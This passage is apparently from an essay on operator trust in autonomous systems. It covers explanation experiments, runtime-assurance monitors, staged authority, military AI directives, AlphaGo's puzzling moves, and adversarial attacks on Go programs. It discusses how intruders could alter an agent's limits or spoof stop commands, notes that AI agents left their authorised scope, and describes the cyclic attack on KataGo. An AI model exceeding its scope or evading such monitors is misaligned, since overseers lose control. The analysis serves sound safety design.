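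A machine's reasons may be knowable even when observation doesn't reveal them. The car's engineers may be able to say whether any part of the software connects balls with children, and if they tell a passenger that it treats a ball as an obstacle, the passenger will expect the swerve. Training therefore has to explain what the machine can detect, what it optimises for, and what it ignores that a person would not. It should also include situations in which the human guess and the machine's actual rule lead to different actions. An instructor could roll a ball in front of the car on a test track, or close a bridge to the truck after heavy rain and let the operator see whether the planner takes mud into account.

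Danks considers another remedy, which is to give machines human-like psychological features so that people's ordinary guesses about them are correct. He thinks this is possible but would require new algorithms and a massive change in how companies develop self-driving cars. It would also give up an advantage of machine learning, which has made enormous gains by not requiring systems to work as people do. For example, AlphaGo's surprise move, which Danks thinks no human player would ever have made, helped it win the game.

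Training operators on a machine's real reasons assumes that somebody knows them. In her doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) argues that as AI systems grow more complex, even experts cannot have a complete and accurate mental model of them. But she also shows that a partial model can support trust. A climber can depend on a partner she doesn't know well to hold the rope, but she needs to believe that they share an understanding of the equipment, the procedures and the task. She may believe this because the partner is an experienced climber. With a robot, Kox suggests, the belief may come from knowing that a certified manufacturer designed it for a specific purpose. The operator is then trusting the manufacturer's account of why the robot acts, which is no longer reliable if an intruder has changed the robot's instructions.

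### Explanations on the spot

An operator who doesn't already know why a machine acts as it does might get an explanation from it when it surprises her. Several experiments have examined how such explanations affect trust.

In an early study, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) gave people an automated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. With an explanation, they trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

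Later experiments studied robots that depart from a plan, which may not be a mistake. In *Explanations and trust* (2023), 148 people watched online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned search path in the first video and left it in a later one. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the one after the deviation included one of four kinds of explanation. After the robot left its path, participants trusted it less, gave it lower ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, and shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. The explanations that best limited the damage attributed the deviation to something the robot had detected around it. The participants only watched, so none of them had to decide whether to follow the robot.

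For *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues had 82 participants, aged about 24 on average, play a virtual military operation alongside a four-legged robot at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The researchers recruited them with flyers, messages and personal requests, so they don't represent trained soldiers. The participants had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter delivery while counting barrels that might be bombs. The robot chose the route, and they had to stay close to it.

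In the training mission, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. In the real mission, it turned off before the river came into view and headed for the riverbed. The robot was silent for half the participants. It gave the others regular updates and, at the turn, announced that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. The researchers also varied how the mission ended. Half the participants reached the drop zone two minutes early, while the rest learned that quicksand had blocked the crossing and they had missed the helicopter.

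Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7 at four points in the real mission. The average across all groups fell from 5.1 before the turn to 4.6 after it, because of lower ratings from participants whose robot gave no explanation. Immediately after the turn, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher than those who had not. The gap narrowed to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it. The explanations did not increase participants' reported workload, which somewhat eases the concern that they would overload operators.

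Participants with the talking robot had heard updates from the start, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the single sentence at the turn. But the groups had not differed in the training mission, when everything went to plan, which suggests that updates alone do little until something unexpected happens. Unlike the other ratings, those for benevolence did not change significantly with either the turn or the explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have persuaded participants that the robot was able and honest without affecting whether they thought it had their interests at heart.

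Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested a surprise that bears more directly on a machine's priorities. In a 20-minute firefighting game, 38 participants needed a robot's help with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come because it was helping someone else out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases, it returned after 30 seconds.

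Players rated their trust from 1 to 10. Trust dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who got the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got the reason, so the explanation made almost no difference at first. By the end of the game, trust had returned to 7.89 among players who got the reason but only to 6.21 among the others. Players who got the reason also rated the robot higher on integrity and teamwork after the game than before it, while the others rated it lower.

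A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed a weaker result. Average scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are too close to provide much evidence of a difference. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could miss a modest effect or exaggerate one. "I'm busy" is also an unusually abrupt reply, so some of the gap in the ratings may be a reaction to rudeness.

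The explanation kept trust from falling in the Dutch experiment but only helped it recover in the British one. A refusal to help may reduce trust more than a change of route does, whatever the reason for the refusal. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal first and think about the reason later. An operator with a minute to decide might therefore override the robot before the explanation had any effect on her.

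### Higher trust and more accurate trust

All these experiments measured whether explanations keep trust up, but an operator needs calibrated trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance similarly, as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

Explanations can increase an operator's trust in a machine without making that trust more accurate. Suppose an operator must accept or reject a machine's answers to yes-or-no questions, and she accepts 70 percent of its correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 80 and 60 percent, she trusts the machine more but is no better at spotting its mistakes. If they instead change the figures to 80 and 30 percent, her trust has become more accurate.

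Her results can improve even in the first case. If the machine is right 75 percent of the time, her share of correct decisions would rise from 65 to 70 percent, only because she follows a usually correct machine more often. If the machine were right only 25 percent of the time, perhaps because someone had tampered with it, the same explanations would lower her share from 55 to 50 percent. An experiment that tests explanations only on a good machine could therefore make them look more useful than they are.

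The experiment by Kox and colleagues shows how an explanation can raise trust without making it more accurate. The robot gave the same reason to everyone who heard one, but for half of them it was wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried. Until the outcome appeared on the screen, these participants trusted the robot about as much as those given a true reason. They could not check the reason when the robot turned, because the river was out of sight. Trust differed between good and bad decisions only after the helicopter had left, when participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed.

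In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both effects directly. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Its advice was right for 75 percent of the cars. Some participants received explanations in ordinary language, and some could see the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications.

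Explanations led participants to follow the advice more often and decide more accurately, but did not help them distinguish right advice from wrong. Separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications had a similar effect. When the two agreed, participants took this as confirmation and followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. When the two conflicted, participants' decisions hardly changed. Judging car prices differs greatly from making decisions about a convoy under threat, and the participants had no history with the system, but the result still fits the pattern that Dzindolet's group found two decades earlier with a very different task.

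Some of the earlier work that Mishra and colleagues review is more encouraging. In one experiment, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. Other research found that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they have an explanation. An operator who can check the machine's reasons has a chance to catch its mistakes, but reasons that only sound sensible make her more comfortable whether or not the machine is right.

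An explanation may also fail to describe what caused the action. A current AI model's written reasoning is evidence about why it acted, but not a reliable record of the cause. Research on how people use such explanations, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), does not establish that the explanations are true.

Designers who want to keep a team working therefore need to be careful about how much trust they aim for. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that teams aim for enough trust for the situation instead of always trying to repair it. Its framework includes measuring signs of trust during a mission and adapting the robot's behaviour in response. If designers used these measurements only to keep trust high, the robot could end up reassuring people most when they ought to be worried about it.

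Suppose the supply truck sends its operator a message as it turns onto the farm track. "Faster route found" is a reason, but she can't check it within a minute. A message that names the closed bridge is more useful, because she can radio the engineers in charge of it. If they confirm the closure, she has evidence that the planner has correct information, though she still has to consider the mud. If they tell her that traffic is crossing normally, she should stop trusting the explanation, whether it came from an outdated map, a software error or somebody who wanted the truck on that track.

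## The case for trusting limits rather than the machine

The case for trusting limits is that an operator doesn't need to predict or understand a machine if she knows the worst it could do and can stop it or undo the result. Suppose her truck turns onto a farm track and she can't find out why. She may still know how much harm it could do there if it is unarmed, moves at walking pace off the road, has fuel for another 20 kilometres and stops when she presses a button. She might then reasonably let it carry on for a few minutes and see where it goes. She can rely on the truck without trusting it, because she trusts the fuel tank, the brakes, the stop button and the people who fitted them.

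The case against unpredictable machines assumed that operators need forecasts accurate enough for what is at stake. Limits lower the stakes, so a rougher forecast will do. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10 units, a failed one costs *M*, and the truck fails with probability *p*. Using it pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × *M*, which means *p* < 10 / (10 + *M*).

If the worst failure would mean a loss of 1,000 units, *p* has to be below about 1 percent. By the earlier calculation, the operator would need to see about 300 trips without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that. If limits cut the worst loss to 10 units, *p* only has to be below 50 percent, and five trips without a failure would be enough.

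However, restricting what the truck can do doesn't limit the harm from failing to deliver. A truck that has stopped safely in a field still hasn't brought the hospital its supplies. If patients will die without them, *M* stays high no matter how tightly the truck is restricted, and the hospital needs a second way of getting supplies.

### Place, time and target

Limiting how long a machine can run also limits how far it can travel. If a truck has a top speed of 30 kilometres an hour and has to stop after ten minutes unless the operator renews its permission, it can't travel more than five kilometres without a renewal.

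Operating limits depend on the machine to different degrees. A boundary in software works only if the software has the right position, so false satellite signals could lead a truck out of its permitted area while its computer still showed it inside. A clock that limits running time or a small fuel tank that limits range still works when the satellite position is wrong. Limits on targets depend most on the machine, because it has to recognise what it has found. A rule that a weapon may attack only radars doesn't protect a civilian transmitter that the weapon has misclassified as a radar.

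An instruction to stay inside an area is weaker than any of these because nothing prevents the machine from leaving. AI agents did leave their authorised scope in 2026.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Runtime assurance enforces limits on a machine while it is working. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an imaginary spacecraft that a neural network steers to dock with another craft. Engineers can't check everything the network might do, so they surround it with a safety system they can check.

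In a typical arrangement, the complex controller issues a command, and a separate monitor calculates where that command would take the machine. If the result is within the limits, the command goes through. If not, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller, which might, for example, slow a spacecraft or back it away. This arrangement can tolerate any degree of unpredictability in the complex controller, provided that the monitor, the switch and the backup all work.

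These parts are attractive because they can be small enough to verify. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) explain in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* why engineers struggle to verify the complex part. Some aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which adaptive software may not do. Testers also tend to check components one at a time and leave their interactions until they test the whole system.

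Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic safeguard on NASA's Mars rover *Curiosity*. During a drive, software checks the rover's state eight times a second and stops the rover if any relevant measurement, such as its tilt, passes a set limit.

A monitor has to act before the machine reaches the boundary. For a truck travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 15 metres a second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop once it starts braking. A monitor that checked eight times a second and acted at once would add at most about 2 metres, while an operator who took a minute to decide would add 900 metres.

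The backup also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is safe for a rover on an empty plain, but a drone can't simply stop in the air and a truck shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. Engineers must therefore make the monitor act while a safe option still exists, which may mean keeping the truck off the crossing until the far side is clear.

Lyons and colleagues discuss a related idea, run-time contracts, in which an autonomous system checks its own behaviour against built-in constraints, changes its response to fit them and reports to its operator. This could reduce the testing needed before use. But if the same software both acts and checks, one fault could disable both functions, so a separate monitor gives better protection.

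### Authority earned in stages

Even with good limits, someone must decide how much freedom to give the machine within them. One approach is to start with very little and add more as evidence accumulates. Hobbs and colleagues proposed their readiness levels for this kind of assessment, through a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

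The proposal has two scales, each from 1 to 9. The autonomy scale measures how mature the technology is. At level 1 it is an idea without code, and by level 4 developers have a prototype running in simulation. By level 6 it runs on realistic computing hardware, and testers have given it abnormal as well as normal inputs. Level 7 requires a demonstration in the final environment or a close imitation. Level 9 requires successful missions in several programmes, with continuous monitoring for anomalies.

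The trust scale rates a system by who finds its performance acceptable and understandable. At levels 1 and 2 this is the designer, at levels 3 and 4 a tester, and at levels 5 to 8 an operator, first in simulation and eventually under conditions known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept the system. If the two scores are far apart, people trust the system too much or too little.

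In the docking example, the spacecraft first practises in orbit with a partner simulated on the ground, so the two cannot collide. Later it approaches a real one, planning its next move at each phase and making it only after operators approve. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest an intermediate test in which two spacecraft 50 kilometres apart manoeuvre as if they were one kilometre apart.

NASA used a similar approach with AEGIS, software that picks out rocks for a rover's instruments to examine. Engineers sent it to the rover *Opportunity* in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for nearly six years and the team was more willing to take a risk. They let the software do more and more of the planning before letting it act on a plan. *Curiosity* has used it routinely since May 2016, and NASA included it in the primary mission of a third rover, *Perseverance*.

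The proposal only partly supports the limits view. Every trust level from 2 upwards requires someone to understand the system's performance, and runtime assurance is optional even at level 9. The levels include little about adversaries, though one mentions securing data. The text is unfinished in places, since it describes the software at level 7 as "early prototypes", the same words it uses at level 3. Hobbs and colleagues call the definitions a starting point and ask people who try them to report back.

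Staged authority also has to be reversible. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a similar scale for machine learning, in which a system returns from level 9 to level 7 after any change. Without such a rule, a new release would keep the authority granted to an older version based on the older version's performance.

The Pentagon has also adopted some staged approvals, mainly to get equipment into use sooner. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo directs officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals for anti-drone systems if tests point to low or manageable risk. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, so someone has to notice when a change is material. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous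 Warfare* describes a plan for the military to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to buy in larger numbers. A system could do well in all three without anyone learning how it behaves at the edge of its permitted area.

### Reversible steps before irreversible ones

Smithson and Ben-Haim, who study decisions under uncertainty, argue that choices people can steer or revoke hold up better under extreme uncertainty than irrevocable ones. Part of the reason is psychological. People fear the unknown less when they can change course, so uncertainty damages their trust less. There is also a practical reason, as a small example can show.

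Suppose the operator can send the truck through a ford that it cannot recross, or by a longer road from which she can recall it. The ford causes no loss if the truck is working properly and a loss of 100 units if something is wrong with it. The road causes a loss of 10 units either way, plus 20 for the recall if something is wrong. If the chance of trouble is *p*, the average loss is 100*p* for the ford and 10 + 20*p* for the road, so the ford is better only if *p* is below one in eight.

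An operator with good records can estimate *p* and choose accordingly. After a surprise, she may have no idea what *p* is, because the records come from a truck that was behaving normally. She knows only that she will lose between 0 and 100 units at the ford, or between 10 and 30 on the road. Choosing the road limits her loss to 30 units, even if she doesn't know whether the surprise came from a fault, a design choice or an attack.

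Software developers often get reversibility by separating a proposal from its execution. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes an AI agent that finds a security flaw and writes a correction, which a human reviewer must approve. He also describes an agent that defends a network and may have permission to isolate computers, revoke passwords or block traffic. A technician can reconnect an isolated computer in minutes, but if a nurse needed it during those minutes to look up a patient's allergies, reconnecting it won't undo any harm to the patient. Designers therefore have to ask whether they can reverse the effects of an action as well as the action itself.

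The operator of an armed drone can cancel steps such as searching, following a vehicle or turning back, but cannot undo a strike. A cautious design would make those steps easy to authorise and require a separate decision for the strike.

### What military rules require

The current American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, relies heavily on limits. Weapons must complete an attack within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". They must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements or to loss of control to unauthorised parties. The directive also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

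The directive requires understanding as well as limits. Operators must be taught how the weapon works and what it can't do, and its controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the supply truck.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but there appears to be no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as letting people monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National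 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thinks the update could signal a major change in policy. People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of military doctrine on choosing targets. The revision includes a forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the forecast comes true, much more will depend on whether the person monitoring can stop an action in time.

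Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card the ministry's research laboratory helped create, summarises some of the directive's requirements. People who work with AI systems must be "suitably qualified and experienced" and understand the systems' behaviour and limits. Designers must make the systems transparent and explainable, and the ministry must assess performance and risk throughout a system's life. Going by this summary, JSP 936 gives even less support than the American directive to the idea that operators don't need to understand their systems.

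### When limits fail

The people who choose the limits may choose badly. If engineers confine the truck to a strip 50 metres either side of its road, it will stop at the first closed bridge. If they allow more room for detours, the wider strip may include the village that convoys have to avoid. Limits on individual trucks also don't prevent the harm that many can do together. Scharre's argument about shared flaws implies that a thousand trucks could each stay within their limits and still block every road to the hospital.

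Defenders can reply that a bad limit is easier to find than a bad decision in a neural network. An officer can lay the permitted strip over a map and see the village in it, and testers can try to drive the truck outside the strip. A commander can cap the number of trucks on the road at once. Dykstra's proposal would help with the remaining mistakes. He accepts that people will only ever partly understand such systems, and wants organisations to write down their assumptions and unknowns, make someone responsible for them and update them as the system changes. If the operator had a note that the strip assumes an open bridge, they would know what to check when the bridge closes.

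An attacker may alter the limits. Dykstra lists delegated authority among attackers' possible targets and points out that anyone who can influence what an AI agent reads may be able to steer it. If the truck's software can change its own permitted area, an intruder who controls the software can change that area too.

The usual answer is to keep the limits where neither the machine nor an intruder on its network can rewrite them, such as in a separate device that only someone with a physical key can change. Rules about who may edit safety software serve the same purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 the Pentagon has required developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to have a human approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

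An attacker who can't loosen the limits could still strand the convoy by imitating the stop command. The White House memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring that no adversary or company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on. But this also means that a manufacturer who discovered a dangerous flaw couldn't switch the trucks off. The military would have to do it, and would need to hear about the flaw quickly.

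A stop command may also arrive too late, or not at all if someone is jamming the radio. Defenders of limits would have the machine stop unless it receives permission to continue. The truck's ten-minute permission works this way, as does the directive's requirement that a weapon break off or request more input. Jamming then stops the truck instead of leaving it to run uncontrolled. This is safer for the village but may help an ambusher, so the designer has to decide which danger is greater on that road. For events that take less than a second, only an automatic safeguard on the machine is fast enough.

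The hardest objection is that the supervisor may be unable to use a stop button well. She needs the authority to press it, evidence that she should, and time to weigh that evidence. If twenty trucks each needed a one-minute decision three times an hour, she would have no time left for a surprise. Dykstra warns that AI systems can produce work faster than people can review it, and that an attacker may target the supervisor's understanding instead of the machine. She may also lack authority in practice, for instance if her commander blames her for every delivery she stops.

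Lyons and colleagues doubt that a person can take over from an autonomous system when it fails, though aircraft certification has long relied on pilots to do so. They cite an analysis of earlier experiments, which found that performance fell most after a failure when the automation had been doing most of the work. A supervisor who has watched the truck drive itself for months may drive poorly when she suddenly has to steer it down a farm track.

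Defenders of limits can concede this and ask less of her. The backup controller should bring the truck to a safe state without her help, so that she only has to decide whether it may continue, and her commander should assign her few enough trucks to make that decision properly. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the part of the truck she doubts. Suppose the satellite fix places the truck on the approved road, but a sealed wheel counter shows that it has turned twice. That disagreement is a reason to keep the truck where it is, even before anyone knows the cause.

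## Judging competence that the operator cannot follow

An operator with a stop button still has to decide when to press it. If her truck leaves the road, she needs to know whether the turn is clever or a mistake. This is hardest to judge when the machine is better at the job than she is. The best-known example comes from a board game.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to a lone white one, in a largely open area five lines from the right edge. The program seemed to be giving up on a group of its own stones lower on the board.

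One of the English-language commentators called AlphaGo's move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. He resigned after move 211. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone proved decisive because about a hundred moves later it was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Observers could see the whole board when AlphaGo made the move. They also knew that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none the previous October, and had beaten Lee the day before. DeepMind's engineers could have told them that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points, so some of its moves look slack to people counting points. Even with all this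 information, observers could not tell whether the stone would help, because they could not read the game far enough ahead.

Google later reported that, by its data, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Strong players may avoid a move because it is bad or because nobody has thought of trying it.

Fan Hui, who had spent five months playing AlphaGo and advising its makers, said move 37 seemed odd at first, but that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. His familiarity with the program may have helped. But he gave this account after AlphaGo had won, and the win is weak evidence about a single move, since a program that won four games out of five could probably have won despite a poor one. An Younggil, another professional, praised Lee's reply to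 the move and thought that control of the game shifted between the players several times afterwards.

### Move 79

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a white stone between two black ones on move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a real mistake. *After 3 Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (Domonoske, 2016) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that this estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. Anyone relying on that estimate would have had no warning for eight moves.

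By then, spectators had some reason to give the program the benefit of the doubt. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* notes that commentators had wondered throughout the match whether AlphaGo's unusual moves were mistakes, and that they usually were not. In the fifth game, the professional Michael Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) suggests that an early move that looked like a mistake may have been creative and new. AlphaGo won that game, but the result didn't settle whether it had made a mistake.

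AlphaGo's makers could not immediately explain move 79 either. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) reports that the lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's activities so the team could look for a bug. They found none, which suggests the mistake came from the program's design rather than a bug.

Google gave Lee's move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. Redmond called move 78 brilliant after the game. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that by the next day Redmond had studied the position and was convinced the move didn't work. Redmond, one of the strongest players present, had a day and the full position in front of him, whereas the truck's operator has a minute and can't see the bridge.

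### Devitt's curve

For Devitt, move 37 illustrates a general hypothesis about competence and trust. If a machine's integrity stays the same, she proposes, people trust it more as its competence rises towards the human level. Trust peaks there and then declines as the machine becomes too competent for people to understand. She calls the relation roughly quadratic but gives no equation. The simplest one with this shape is

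*T* = *M* − *k*(*C* − *H*)²

where *T* is trust, *C* is the machine's competence, *H* is the human level, *M* is the highest trust anyone gives it, and *k* sets how quickly trust falls on either side. Taken literally, it implies that people would trust a superb machine no more than one that fell equally far short of human ability. Devitt's argument needs only the decline, not the symmetry.

Devitt states that "this model needs empirical testing", but puts the burden of proof on developers to show how trust can survive once competence exceeds human understanding. She reasons that people judge an action partly by what they know about whoever took it. A Go player might ask about a human opponent's teachers, reading and past games, and use the answers to interpret a puzzling move. Lee had little comparable information about AlphaGo. Devitt also cites Smithson's argument that people dislike systems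 that contradict their own forecasts, and trust a system less if they don't know all the ways it can fail.

Her curve combines a machine's competence with the difficulty of following it. The difficulty often increases with competence but need not, and in her account it is the difficulty that lowers trust. People trust a pocket calculator, for example, even though it is far better at arithmetic than any person, because they know what it is doing and can check the answer.

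Lee is also an awkward example because he was AlphaGo's opponent and wasn't relying on it. Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and strong amateur player, was in the operator's position. He placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and he played move 37 regardless of what he thought of it.

Another part of Devitt's chapter suggests that the peak may be in the wrong place. She observes that people demand more competence from machines than from one another. A single picture wrongly labelled as a starfish can end someone's trust in an image-recognition program, and the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot caused much more doubt than the crashes human drivers cause all the time. If people hold machines to a higher standard, a machine only as good as a person would not yet have earned their full trust.

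### Tests of the curve

Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, varied both how well a machine performed and how easy it was to follow. Eighty people, with an average age of 20, played an online search game. Each round had a hidden seven-by-seven grid of circles, five to fifteen of which had a differently coloured centre. Participants had 20 seconds to find those circles with a small spotlight while an automated searcher moved over the same grid. They then learned how many the searcher had found and estimated the total. After seeing the right answer, they rated their trust in the searcher from 1 to 9.

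The searcher reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the targets it passed over, depending on its colour, and participants had to discover this for themselves. It also moved in one of three ways. The "lawnmower" went up and down the grid in a fixed pattern, the "random" searcher wandered, and the "omniscient" one went straight to each target. To someone who couldn't see the targets, the omniscient searcher's path looked much like wandering.

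Each participant played 63 rounds. For 42 participants, the searcher's capability varied from round to round, and for the other 38 it stayed the same for 21 rounds at a time. Dekarske and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that 0 was that person's lowest and 1 the highest. In both groups, average trust rose with the share of finds the searcher reported. The first group's averages were 0.18 for the searcher that reported 20 percent of its finds, 0.37 for the one that reported half and 0.53 for the one that reported everything. The second group's were 0.22, 0.37 and 0.57.

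Capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Trust also depended on what happened in earlier rounds. Adding this history to the statistical model cut the typical prediction error from 0.097 to 0.067 in the first group and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the second. But a model fitted to the first group predicted the second group's ratings slightly less accurately than capability alone did, so the pattern may not carry over from one sequence of experiences to another.

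No participant could match the best searcher, because even a perfect player couldn't cover the grid in 20 seconds. That counts against a simple version of Devitt's curve, in which superhuman performance alone reduces trust, but not against a version based on understanding, because participants saw the true total after every round and could check the searcher's report. An earlier analysis by Dekarske and Joshi, cited in the 2024 paper, found that people gave higher trust ratings to searchers whose strategies were easier to read, which supports the part of Devitt's argument about comprehension. The 2024 models can't show how much capability would make up for a confusing strategy, because the experiment's design confounded the two.

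Newer experiments with AI assistants also show trust rising with competence, though not steadily. In 2026, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* compared three levels of competence in a language model. Trust rose by about 2.0 points from the lowest level to the middle one, but by only 0.3 from the middle to the highest, which was barely statistically significant. At still higher competence, trust might start to fall, as Devitt predicts, or stay level.

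People may also fail to notice competence, or give it little weight. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but neither the extra functions nor the rationale reliably changed participants' trust in it. Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent tended to trust it more, but this is a correlation and may run in either direction.

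None of these experiments put people under the command of a machine whose decisions they could not check, so the right-hand side of Devitt's curve, where she expects trust to fall, remains largely untested.

### Whether trust ought to fall

Devitt imagines AlphaGo as a platoon commander that orders soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them. The soldiers feel that going there would put their own lives or those of civilians at unnecessary risk. She points out that soldiers have a duty to disobey obviously unlawful orders, and argues that in such cases they ought not to trust the machine "even if the AI proves to be more competent than human decision makers".

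This is a claim about what soldiers should do, while the curve predicts what people will do. The duty to disobey is also too narrow for the example. It covers obviously unlawful orders, such as an order to shell a hospital, but an order to occupy an unpromising hill is only puzzling, and soldiers follow puzzling orders from human officers. However, they can ask a human officer for her reasons, and a court can punish her if she gives a criminal order.

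An operator who overrides a machine whenever it seems wrong can lose the benefit of its better judgment. Suppose the machine gets 98 percent of yes-or-no decisions right and the operator gets 80 percent right, with independent errors. Only the machine will be right in 19.6 percent of cases, and only the operator in 1.6 percent, so they will disagree in about 21 percent. If she overrode the machine every time they disagreed, about 92 percent of her overrides would be mistakes.

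*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who combines her own judgment with an AI system's. The worker doesn't realise that the two judgments rest partly on the same information, so she counts some of it twice. This double counting makes her less accurate with a weak system than without one. A better system helps her because the information it adds outweighs the double counting. If the system is strong enough, it is more accurate alone than when combined with her judgment. When she trusts the system more, a weak one does more harm, but a system has to be stronger before it does better without her. The model is theoretical and does not show that real workers behave this way.

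Devitt's conclusion can still be right when mistakes do serious harm. The break-even reasoning for the supply truck applies here too. If refusing neither helps nor harms and the machine is right in 92 percent of surprises, the soldiers should refuse when a wrong order would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a right one would do good. This holds even if they believe the machine is a better judge than they are.

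Both calculations assume that the machine is as reliable in the puzzling case as it is in general, but an opponent can choose cases in which it is less reliable.

### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

AlphaGo played better than experts expected, but later Go programs surprised them by losing to strategies that would not fool amateurs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They played Go badly but tricked KataGo into serious blunders. The trick also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned it well enough to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

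In the main version, the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and doesn't save it in time. The defence is quite easy to explain to a novice.

KataGo's developer began training it on such positions in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). After the added training, the original attacker no longer won a single game. The researchers then retrained the attacker against the defended program, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence, and it won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. They also found an unrelated trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

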